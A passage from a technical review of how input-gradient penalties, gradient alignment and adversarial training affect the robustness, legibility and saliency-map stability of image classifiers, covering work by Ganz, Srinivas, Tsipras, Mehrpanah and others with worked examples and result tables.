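Ganz and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy problem with two classes in alternating clusters along a straight line in a plane. The midpoint between neighbouring clusters was about 22 from each centre, and the attacker could move each point by up to 15. A normally trained network classified every test point correctly before the attack and none after it, because its boundary ran close to the points. A network trained with nearest-neighbour targets classified 75.5% correctly under attack.

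### Results by dataset

The table gives accuracy (%) on clean images, under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and under AutoAttack with a per-pixel budget. The per-pixel budget is 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on STL. Ganz and colleagues do not state the budgets for Tiny ImageNet. STL has only 5,000 training images, while Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes. All networks are 18-layer ResNets except for one small vision transformer. Normally trained networks scored at most 2.4% under any of these attacks.

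| Dataset | Class-average targets | Diffusion targets | Adversarial training, per-pixel | Adversarial training, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4 / 47.3 / 11.2 | 78.6 / 55.4 / 24.0 | 82.5 / 56.6 / 37.6 | 86.8 / 60.8 / 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 79.0 / 13.7 / 0.2 | 85.8 / 61.0 / 22.1 | 62.2 / 42.8 / 24.6 | 72.8 / 43.0 / 8.1 |
| STL | 70.7 / 58.9 / 33.7 | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 |
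| CIFAR-100 | 58.9 / 19.9 / 2.8 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.0 / 19.2 / 3.1 | 57.4 / 25.2 / 5.5 | | |

The class-average targets require no other model, so distillation from a robust classifier cannot explain their results. On CIFAR-10 these targets raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from zero to 47.3%. They helped much less against per-pixel attacks, and Ganz and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean nature of the cosine. On the transformer they gave almost no protection against per-pixel attacks.

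The diffusion targets gave better robustness in every test. But they come from a separate model that was trained on noisy images, so part of their advantage may be due to a form of training with noise.

How alignment compares with adversarial training depends on how strong the adversarially trained baseline is. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, diffusion targets scored 13.6 points below per-pixel adversarial training at 8/255, and that baseline was weak compared with the similar RobustBench network, which scores 43.2%. Alignment beat adversarial training on STL and, except under per-pixel attack, on the transformer. In both cases, adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 28 points relative to normal training. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, and here it was used either with few images or on a transformer trained from scratch. The diffusion targets raised the transformer's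 clean accuracy above that of normal training (80.5%), so they may have helped as a general regularizer.

Gains were smaller on datasets with more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, diffusion targets raised per-pixel accuracy to only 5.5%, with no adversarially trained network for comparison. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* cites these small gains as a limitation of the approach.

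Alignment generalized better than adversarial training to larger Euclidean attacks. When the budget doubled to 1.0, the diffusion-aligned ResNet scored 30.4% on CIFAR-10, while the network adversarially trained at 0.5 scored 18.8%. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at the larger budget would do better, but with much lower clean accuracy. They also found that a larger λ made the network more robust and its gradients look more like the target classes. To judge the gradients, they changed images until the network strongly favoured a chosen class, then looked for features of that class.

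### Adding alignment to adversarial training

Ganz and colleagues also added their alignment term to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using ordinary PGD training with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and TRADES with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 and a larger network. TRADES penalizes the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

| Training | Clean | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
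|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| With alignment | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |
| TRADES, per-pixel | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| With alignment | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |

The gains were largest against the type of attack that the network had not trained on, at 3.9 points for PGD training and 5.3 for TRADES. Against the attack used in training, they were 0.9 and 2.2 points. The 0.9-point gain could be chance, since the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The TRADES result is more convincing because all three accuracies improved. Adversarial training had already given both networks recognizable gradients, so the extra term provided a benefit beyond that of adversarial training.

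On its own, alignment trained 2.1 times as fast as seven-step PGD training and 6.1 times as fast as 20-step training. These figures exclude the time spent training the diffusion model, which took several more hours on CIFAR-10.

### Image edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a much simpler target on ImageNet, a map of the image's edges. They computed it by measuring how strongly brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom around each pixel, then adding the squares of the two values. This requires no second network or class pictures.

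They first checked how closely saliency maps follow this edge map in Swin-B transformers, using 10,000 validation images. They correlated each pixel's log saliency with its log edge strength. The average correlation was −0.45 for a normally trained network and +0.56 for both the network trained with a gradient-norm penalty and the adversarially trained one. The normally trained network therefore tended to be more sensitive in flat parts of the image, and the robust networks along edges.

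They then trained a network with a loss that included the cosine between a class-score gradient and the edge map. At each step they drew one class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability. The loss did not penalize the gradient's size. After 128 passes through the data, the network classified 76.80% of clean images correctly and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. That robust accuracy is about 60% of what adversarial training achieves, and well below the 51.58% reached with the gradient-norm penalty.

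Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but the correlations fit this claim less well. The edge-trained network's saliency maps followed edges more closely than those of any other network (+0.61), yet it was the least robust of the three defended networks. The correlation for its loss gradient was +0.39, compared with +0.57 for the other two defended networks.

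Two variants failed, and the second also shows that a legible map is not enough for robustness. When the researchers aligned the loss gradient, rather than the class-score gradient, with the edges, training made no progress in 27 passes through the data and the gradients stayed noisy. When they aligned the saliency map, which uses absolute values, training succeeded but the network was not robust. Its gradients flipped between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, which the absolute values hid. For four neighbouring pixels on an edge, the gradients (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) give the same saliency map, but only the second points towards the edge.

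### Whether alignment works by shrinking gradients

Alignment could also improve robustness by making the gradient smaller, even without a size penalty. Suppose a gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with its target. Its component along the target has length 0.1, and the rest is noise. If training raises the cosine to 0.5 by removing noise and leaves the component along the target unchanged, the gradient's length drops to 0.2. The network could also raise the cosine by strengthening the component along the target, but the alignment term doesn't favour this over removing noise.

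Neither experiment without a size penalty shows how much this happened. Ganz and colleagues describe their method as penalizing the gradient's direction regardless of its length, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the edge loss has no built-in limit on the norm. These statements describe the losses, not the trained networks, and neither paper reports gradient norms for its aligned networks.

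At 4/255, though, the edge-trained network withstood AutoAttack on 35% of images and a normally trained one on practically none, so on those 35% the gradient almost certainly became much smaller relative to the score gap. Alignment therefore probably protects the network by shrinking the gradient, but a recognizable gradient direction might also add robustness beyond what a small gradient provides. Only Noack and colleagues compared the two directly, and they found that it did.

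### Masking with the network's own saliency map

*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a later method, J-SIGR, which adds two terms to the cross-entropy, each with a weight of 0.5. The first penalizes the size of the gradients of all the class scores. The second uses a mask to penalize the loss gradient only on pixels where the network's own saliency falls below a threshold. The mask works like the one in the "right for the right reasons" penalty, except that it comes from the network instead of a person.

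To make the saliency map, they took the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passed it through a small extra layer. They optimized this layer against a second network trained to distinguish the maps from real images, so the gradient has to resemble a picture. The journal version, *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Interpretable Adversarial Defense* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), describes a simpler map, the absolute gradient multiplied by the image. A black pixel therefore always has zero saliency in this map, however strongly the network reacts to it.

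A mask of this kind reinforces whatever the network already relies on. In Decoy MNIST, a network that relies on the grey swatch to predict the label would have high saliency there, so the mask would leave the gradient on the swatch unpenalized and penalize the gradient on the digit. The method can make a network's saliency more concentrated, but it uses no information about which features should matter.

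On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy and 57.6% under PGD, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for PGD training. These results are surprisingly high. They used seven PGD steps at 8/255, and mostly a small 20-layer network. The RobustBench network that reached a similar 58.5% needed 100 million extra images and was tested with AutoAttack, which is not among the attacks Liu and colleagues list.

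The other tests don't fully rule out gradient masking. Adversarial images transferred from a PGD-trained network did less damage than white-box attacks, leaving accuracy at 78.1%, but such images are known to transfer badly. Two attacks that do not use the network's own gradients, one based on queries and one on a substitute model, each fooled the network on about 49% of 200 test images. The remaining accuracy of about 51% is lower than under white-box PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking but not proof, because the attacks may have used different budgets.

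Liu and colleagues also repeated Ross and Doshi-Velez's human study with 11 people and MNIST digits altered by JSMA. Participants chose the attacker's target label for 20.2% of the images made to fool a network with the selective penalty, compared with 16.4% for the uniform gradient penalty and 0.0% for distillation. The last two figures are identical to those Ross and Doshi-Velez published in 2018, so Liu and colleagues may have reused them instead of measuring them again. If so, the percentages come from two different groups of people, and the difference of about four points is too small to mean much.

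## Why regularized models have legible gradients

The networks in the previous section had recognizable gradients because researchers trained the gradients to match a picture. Other networks develop recognizable gradients without such a target, because their training makes them less sensitive to small changes in the input. Shrinking a gradient does not by itself make it legible, so the training must also affect its direction.

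### Legible gradients without a target

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD to adversarially train networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, which groups some of the original classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". They displayed each network's loss gradient as an image after only scaling and clipping it. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would notice. Small perturbations in training were enough to produce this effect, at most 4/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.005, or just over one brightness level, on the reduced ImageNet.

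They also followed the gradients much further than any attacker would. On the reduced ImageNet, they let PGD change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, although the networks trained against Euclidean attacks had faced distances of up to 1. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original when they attacked an ordinary network, but often like an example of another class when they attacked an adversarially trained one. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen much the same when they attacked penalized networks on digits.

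Tsipras and colleagues explain the legible gradients by arguing that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes in pixels. People ignore these changes too, so the network should rely on features closer to the ones people use. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives a similar reason, that robust networks mainly use the robust features of the training data.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether legible gradients require adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of each image. Their ImageNet ResNet-50 had been trained on images with random noise but never on adversarial examples. They picked a target class, estimated the gradient of its smoothed score from 20 noisy copies, and followed it for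 a Euclidean distance of up to 40. The resulting images resembled the target class.

They also generated pictures by starting from a random image with the average colours and layout of a class. The results looked like the class but often lacked overall coherence. A solar dish, for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. With a noise standard deviation of 1.0, the method tended to produce a single object, while with 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the image.

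SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies to clean up the maps of ordinary networks, so some of this effect may come from the averaging itself. Kaur and colleagues did not determine the cause and called for research into it.

### Directions on and off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation for legible gradients based on the idea that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but almost every random choice of those numbers looks like television static. Researchers therefore often assume that real images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Similarly, a railway line runs through three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance along the track, is enough to give a train's position.

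The tangent space at an image consists of the directions in which the image can change very slightly and stay on the manifold. Slightly turning an animal's head would be a step in the tangent space, while adding static would be almost entirely a step at right angles to it. Srinivas and colleagues call the first kind of change on-manifold noise and the second off-manifold noise.

Any input gradient splits into a part in the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. The first of their two measures is the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length,

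‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

where f is one output of the network and P∇f is the part of the gradient in the tangent space. A share of 0 means that the gradient lies entirely on the manifold. The second measure uses random noise u, which has the same variance in every direction, and its off-manifold part u_off:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where E is the average over the noise. This is the share of the network's reaction to noise that the off-manifold part produces on its own.

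Their first theorem states that the two measures are equal when the noise is very small. Small off-manifold noise therefore leaves a network's output unchanged exactly when the network's gradient lies on the manifold. The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion to approximate the change in the output as ∇f · u, where u is the noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (∇f · u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the first measure.

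If x₂ never varies in the data, the manifold is the x₁ axis, and the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ has an off-manifold share of 16/25, or 0.64. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both pixels typically moves the score by 0.05, and noise in x₂ alone moves it by 0.04. The ratio of the squares, 0.04²/0.05², is again 0.64.

For a linear score, the two measures agree at any noise level. A neural network's score is nonlinear, and the manifold may be curved, so for neural networks the theorem covers only small noise. With larger noise, a step at right angles to the manifold might land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the result to hold approximately at larger noise levels.

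Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) had already found, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) had proposed, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, that people find an explanation sensible when it lies in the manifold's tangent space. The first theorem connects the two ideas by showing that a network that withstands off-manifold changes must have gradients in the tangent space.

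### The ideal classifier and the distractor

Not every part of a real image helps to identify the class. In a task with cats and dogs photographed in all kinds of places, the animal determines the label and the background carries no information about it. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the remaining pixels, the distractor, statistically independent of the label.

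Their second theorem concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable every image is under every class. Its input gradient lies entirely on the signal. This gradient is the difference that Ganz and colleagues estimated with a diffusion model. Written out for class i, it is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j),

where the sum averages the directions for all classes, weighted by the class probabilities. On a distractor pixel, these directions are taken to be the same for every class, so the average equals the first term and the two cancel.

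For example, suppose the ideal classifier gives an image an 88% probability of being a cat and a 12% probability of being a dog. Brightening one signal pixel raises the log-probability of the image at a rate of 2 among cats and lowers it at a rate of 1 among dogs. The weighted average is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.64, so the gradient for "cat" on this pixel is 2 − 1.64 = 0.36. On a background pixel where the rate is 5 for both animals, the average is also 5, so the gradient is zero.

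From this, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients are legible to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that involves the signal. The hypothesis connects a mathematical property to human perception, and neither theorem proves it.

### Why a uniform penalty removes off-manifold directions

A gradient-norm penalty penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, as do randomized smoothing and adversarial training with a Euclidean budget. But training combines the penalty with the cross-entropy, which depends only on the training images, and these lie on the data manifold. Shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient therefore makes the network's predictions worse, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not.

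Two training points are enough to work this through. Class A is at (1, 0) and class B at (−1, 0), and the gap between their scores is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starting from the weights (3, −4). At both points the correct class leads by w₁, so the training loss with a gradient-norm penalty is

log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

The weight w₂ doesn't appear in the cross-entropy because x₂ is zero in all the data, so training without a penalty never changes it. The classifier labels both points correctly, but an attacker can reach the decision boundary from (1, 0) by moving a Euclidean distance of 0.6, mostly along x₂.

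With λ = 0.01, the penalty acts on both weights alike, but the cross-entropy counteracts it only for w₁. So w₂ decays to zero, while w₁ settles at 2.82, where the two effects balance. The gradient then lies entirely on the manifold, and an attacker has to move the full distance of 1 to reach the midpoint between the classes.

The example also shows what happens if the penalty is too weak or too strong. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, w₂ is still −3.92 after 1,000 updates. With λ = 1, w₂ vanishes quickly, but w₁ falls to 0.22, and the probability of the correct class is only 56%.

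Srinivas and colleagues give a second argument from linear models. If a linear model is trained with weight decay, its weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin, so do the weights, and the model ignores any change perpendicular to the surface. Neural networks share weights between directions, so reducing sensitivity to one direction may affect another. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training has the same effect in a neural network, and they rely on experiments for that step.

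### Measurements on trained networks

The main experiment used 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one of four methods: a gradient-norm penalty, training on noisy images as in randomized smoothing, a smoothness penalty on the difference between the outputs for a clean image and a noisy one, or adversarial training with Euclidean PGD. Each method was run at a range of strengths, with ten random seeds per setting.

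The true manifold of photographs is unknown, so the researchers estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers, here 128, and reconstructs the image from them. This gives a 128-dimensional tangent space at every image. They then added random changes of a fixed size inside and outside this space and measured how much the model's output changed.

With little or no regularization, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As regularization got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, until off-manifold sensitivity was the lower of the two. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply at the same point. The results were consistent across types of regularization.

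These curves are weaker evidence about the gradient than they appear to be, because a network can react less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones while most of its gradient is still off the manifold. The estimated tangent space contains 128 of 3,072 dimensions, so a gradient pointing in a random direction has about 96% of its squared length off the manifold. A network with such a gradient still reacts equally to on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length, because the off-manifold noise is spread over 23 times as many dimensions. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie on the manifold, on-manifold noise would have to change the output about 4.8 times as much as off-manifold noise.

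To measure legibility, Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They denoised the image with the model, subtracted the original, and divided by the noise variance. Then they compared the result with the network's input gradient using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look. LPIPS compares the responses of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to each picture, and other researchers had found that it matches human judgements well.

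Similarity rose gradually with regularization strength, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. On ImageNet, the gradients of adversarially trained networks also grew more similar to the diffusion model's as robustness increased. The experiments on ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels included networks trained at excessive strength, and both accuracy and similarity fell in those networks.

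The researchers chose the diffusion model's noise level to make its picture look as good as possible, so the comparison picture was not entirely independent of the desired result. But they did this before running any comparison with LPIPS, so the choice could not favour particular networks. No person judged the gradients in a controlled test. The diffusion model's direction covers the whole image, including any distractor, whereas the ideal classifier's gradient would be zero on the distractor. High similarity between a gradient and this direction is therefore evidence that the gradient lies on the data manifold, but it cannot show that the gradient picks out the signal.

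In a separate experiment, Srinivas and colleagues used images that each contained an MNIST digit with the letter "A" directly above or below it. The digit was the signal, and the letter was a distractor because it was the same in every image. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet, which also had legible gradients. This supports the hypothesis, although a fixed letter on a black background is much easier to ignore than the scenery in a photograph.

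### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues divide the range of regularization strengths into three regimes.

| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold changes | Reaction to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling but still high | About constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | About constant | Still high | Legible |
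| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops sharply | Less legible |

In the excessive regime, the network is insensitive to changes that should alter its answer, such as those that turn a cat into a dog. This seems to conflict with Stutz and colleagues' conclusion that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalization and therefore desirable, but the two claims probably concern different changes. Some on-manifold changes, such as turning the cat's head, don't change the correct label, and a network robust to them classifies more images correctly. A strong penalty flattens the output along every on-manifold direction, including those that separate the classes.

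According to Srinivas and colleagues, robustness benchmarks should distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold changes, and a network should not be more robust than the ideal classifier. The second recommendation is hard to apply to photographs because the ideal classifier is unknown. Calling a model "Bayes-aligned" is also a hypothesis, based on high accuracy and similarity to a diffusion model. Models with the most legible gradients may still have somewhat lower clean accuracy, as the ImageNet transformers in earlier sections did.

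The regimes help explain why a larger penalty does not always make gradients more legible. They are also consistent with the behavior of Ross and Doshi-Velez's SVHN networks, which stopped responding to the input at the strongest penalties.

### Weak points in the argument

The definition of a distractor doesn't guarantee the cancellation in the second theorem. Suppose one pixel is x₁ = y + n and another is x₂ = n, where y is the label, either 1 or −1, and n is random lighting. The second pixel alone carries no information about the label, so it counts as a distractor. But the ideal classifier uses x₁ − x₂, which removes the lighting and gives the label exactly, so its gradient is as large on the distractor as on the signal. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

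The proof also assumes that the directions for all the classes lie in the same tangent space. If every image of class A lies on the line x₂ = 0 and every image of class B on the line x₂ = 1, the tangent space at any image is horizontal, but the classes differ only vertically, so the ideal classifier's gradient would be perpendicular to the manifold. It is not known whether photographs of different classes form one connected surface or several separate ones. If they are separate, the ideal classifier is also undefined between them, because no images exist there. Srinivas and colleagues define it there by assuming a slightly blurred version of the data distribution, such as a diffusion model produces.

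Some tasks have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST, the background is uniformly black and the whole digit is informative. In a task with many varied classes, the background may help to predict the class. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space. Even the ideal classifier's gradient would cover the whole image on such a dataset, and they acknowledge that it could not be interpretable in the sense of picking out the relevant part.

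Confounds make this problem worse because they are part of the signal in the training data, so a legible gradient might clearly show the grey swatch in Decoy MNIST. Srinivas and colleagues explicitly assume that the background has no such spurious link with the label.

Gradients on the manifold do not guarantee robustness either, as a toy task from Tsipras and colleagues shows. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Thousands of others are each only weakly correlated with the label, but together they predict it almost perfectly. With 10,000 weak features, each might have an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Changing each weak feature by 0.06 shifts its average to that of the wrong class. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. Every feature carries information about the label, so there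 is no distractor, and no direction is off the manifold. The ideal classifier satisfies the second theorem but is easy to attack.

In this case, adversarial training would suppress directions that help predict the label, which goes beyond the off-manifold explanation. If photographs contain many faint predictive features, as Tsipras and colleagues suspect, robust networks have legible gradients partly because training reduced their reliance on features that people cannot see. That would also explain some of the loss of clean accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues do not distinguish between them.

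### Replies and tests since 2024

Srinivas later called the underlying difficulty "gradient multiplicity", explaining in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients. The weights (3, −4) and (3, 0) in the example above give identical answers whenever x₂ is zero. A smoothness constraint makes the choice between such models less arbitrary.

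The gradients of individual class scores are even more arbitrary. Adding 100x₂ to the scores of both classes leaves every probability the same, on and off the manifold, but adds 100 to each score's gradient on x₂. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and François Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For this reason, the paper uses the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to steer image generation towards a class. This arbitrariness also matters for the legibility measurements, because Srinivas and colleagues used gradients of the scores before the softmax.

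Much of the work since 2024 builds on the off-manifold explanation without testing it again. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses it to motivate an explanation method that follows paths along an estimated manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's answer. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that face recognition models with more adversarial robustness leaked more to model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct people's faces from a trained model. The gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth of the face being reconstructed. The paper offers alignment with the signal manifold as one possible explanation.

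*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) is more critical of the gradient penalty. It analyses a version that penalizes only the gradient of the correct class's score, and argues that this misses features that affect classes differently. If the correct class's score is flat but a wrong class's score rises steeply along x₂, the penalty is zero, yet an attacker can still use x₂ to close the gap between the two scores. The paper proposes smoothing a combination of all the class scores instead. Its objection is weaker against a penalty on the cross-entropy gradient, which depends on the gaps between scores.

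*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a different manifold, the set of all images that a network would assign to a class. In ordinary networks, this set has far too many dimensions, and samples from it look like noise to people. The paper found that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions. That finding is hard to reconcile with complete insensitivity to off-manifold changes. With the weights (2.82, 0), the model assigns (1, 1,000) to class A with the same confidence as (1, 0), so the set extends without limit in the off-manifold direction. The two accounts may still be compatible, because the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues concerns small changes near real images, while samples from the network's own set can be far from any real image.

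Other studies asked whether robust networks see as people do, a stronger claim than that their gradients look sensible. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models on measures of human-likeness and on accuracy under AutoAttack. The six measures that correlated most positively with robust accuracy all concerned texture selectivity. This suggests that any resemblance between robust networks and human vision lies mainly in low-level processing, and it gives little support to the idea that these networks recognize objects as people do.

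In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Itay Reznik asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image and tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers could predict their choices. The classifiers were right 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. However, on images optimized to make two other models disagree, all four classifiers did better than chance, though still worse than the other participants' majority. Another 17 robust models that were not used to create the images showed the same pattern. A robust network's gradient may therefore trace an object's outline even when the network puts the object in a category that most people would reject.

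## Whether explanations become more stable and more faithful

A gradient can trace an object's outline and still be a poor explanation. An explanation should also be stable and faithful to what drives the network's output, and ideally sparse, with a few pixels standing out from the rest. Researchers were slow to measure these properties. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, knew of no earlier work that had measured how interpretable loss gradients are.

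### Why a map can change while the prediction stays the same

The input gradient is the slope of the output at one point, so the saliency map changes wherever the slope changes. Take the score x₁ + 10 · ReLU(x₂ − 0.9). At x₂ = 0.899 the ReLU is off, the gradient is (1, 0), and the map highlights only x₁. At x₂ = 0.901 the gradient is (1, 10), and the map highlights mostly x₂. The score rises by only 0.01 between these two points, which would rarely change the prediction.

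Curvature limits how fast this can happen. If the slope changes at a rate of at most C, moving the image a distance r changes the gradient by at most C · r. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a one-layer network with the output H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function. The gradient is H′(w · x) · w, and moving from x to x′ changes it by at most

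max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

The bound shows that a sharply bending activation function and large weights both make maps less stable. However, the gradient of a one-layer network is always a multiple of w, so only its size and sign can change. This is why the example above needs a second unit.

People usually rescale a map before they look at it, so its stability depends on how much the gradient changes relative to its length, which is about C · r/‖g‖. Dividing all the scores by ten shrinks the curvature and the score gradient equally, so the maps stay as unstable as before. To make maps more stable, a penalty has to reduce curvature by a larger factor than it reduces the gradient. The ratio of average curvature to average gradient length was about 2.5 in the ImageNet transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient-norm penalty, and about 35,000 in the normally trained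 one. This suggests far more stable maps, although they did not measure map stability.

### An explicit penalty against a large learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour did measure it, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. For each image x, they search for a small perturbation that leads to an image x′ with the largest value of

‖ e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖ ‖ − γ · ‖l(x) − l(x′)‖,

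where e is the map, l is the list of log-probabilities for all classes and γ is a constant. The first part scales both maps to length one and takes the distance between them. This is 0 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 10) it is 1.34. The second part counts against perturbations that change the network's output, so the search favours those that alter only the map.

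The table gives accuracy and sensitivity for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is lower for more stable explanation maps.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
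| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The explicit penalty that Mehrpanah and colleagues call "curvature regularization" is an ordinary gradient-norm penalty, the squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability. The penalty cut the ResNet's sensitivity by more than four fifths and raised its accuracy. On a small dataset, it may have improved generalization, as Drucker and Le Cun intended such penalties to do.

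The method they recommend, implicit curvature regularization, adds no penalty and only raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. If the loss along one weight is a parabola with curvature κ, an update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηκ, so training overshoots further each time when κ is above 2/η. Training can therefore settle only where κ is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and only where κ is below 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

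This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas map stability depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies inputs by weights. If the output depends only on the product of one weight w and one input x, the curvature along x is (w/x)² times the curvature along w. A flatter loss in the weights therefore means a flatter loss in the input, unless w grows relative to x. The proof by Mehrpanah and colleagues assumes that no similar growth occurs in the network as a whole. It also assumes a smooth loss, although the ResNet-50's ReLUs make its loss non-smooth.

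The large learning rate added no training time, while training with the explicit penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training. Others have found a smaller overhead for the gradient-norm penalty, such as a factor of 2.5 for the ImageNet transformer. The comparison also makes the ordinary networks look somewhat worse than necessary, because they differ from the implicitly regularized ones only in the learning rate, and theirs was poorly chosen if it gave 77% accuracy when another gave 83%.

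Swapping smooth activations into the trained ResNet reduced its accuracy to chance level but gave perfectly stable maps, with a sensitivity of 0.00, so a stability score means little without the accuracy. When trained with smooth activations from the start, the ResNet was almost as accurate as with ReLUs, and its maps were about as stable as with the explicit penalty. In the transformer, sensitivity was low under every kind of training, and the differences were small compared with the variation.

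These findings may not apply to the attention maps that people often use to explain transformers. Attention weights pass through a softmax, and larger learning rates concentrated them on fewer patches, which made the attention maps more sensitive to perturbations.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block to adversarially trained networks. The block blurs the output of an early layer with a Gaussian filter, recombines the channels and adds the result to the unblurred output. This changes the architecture instead of adding a penalty, but it also aims to make the input gradient vary more smoothly.

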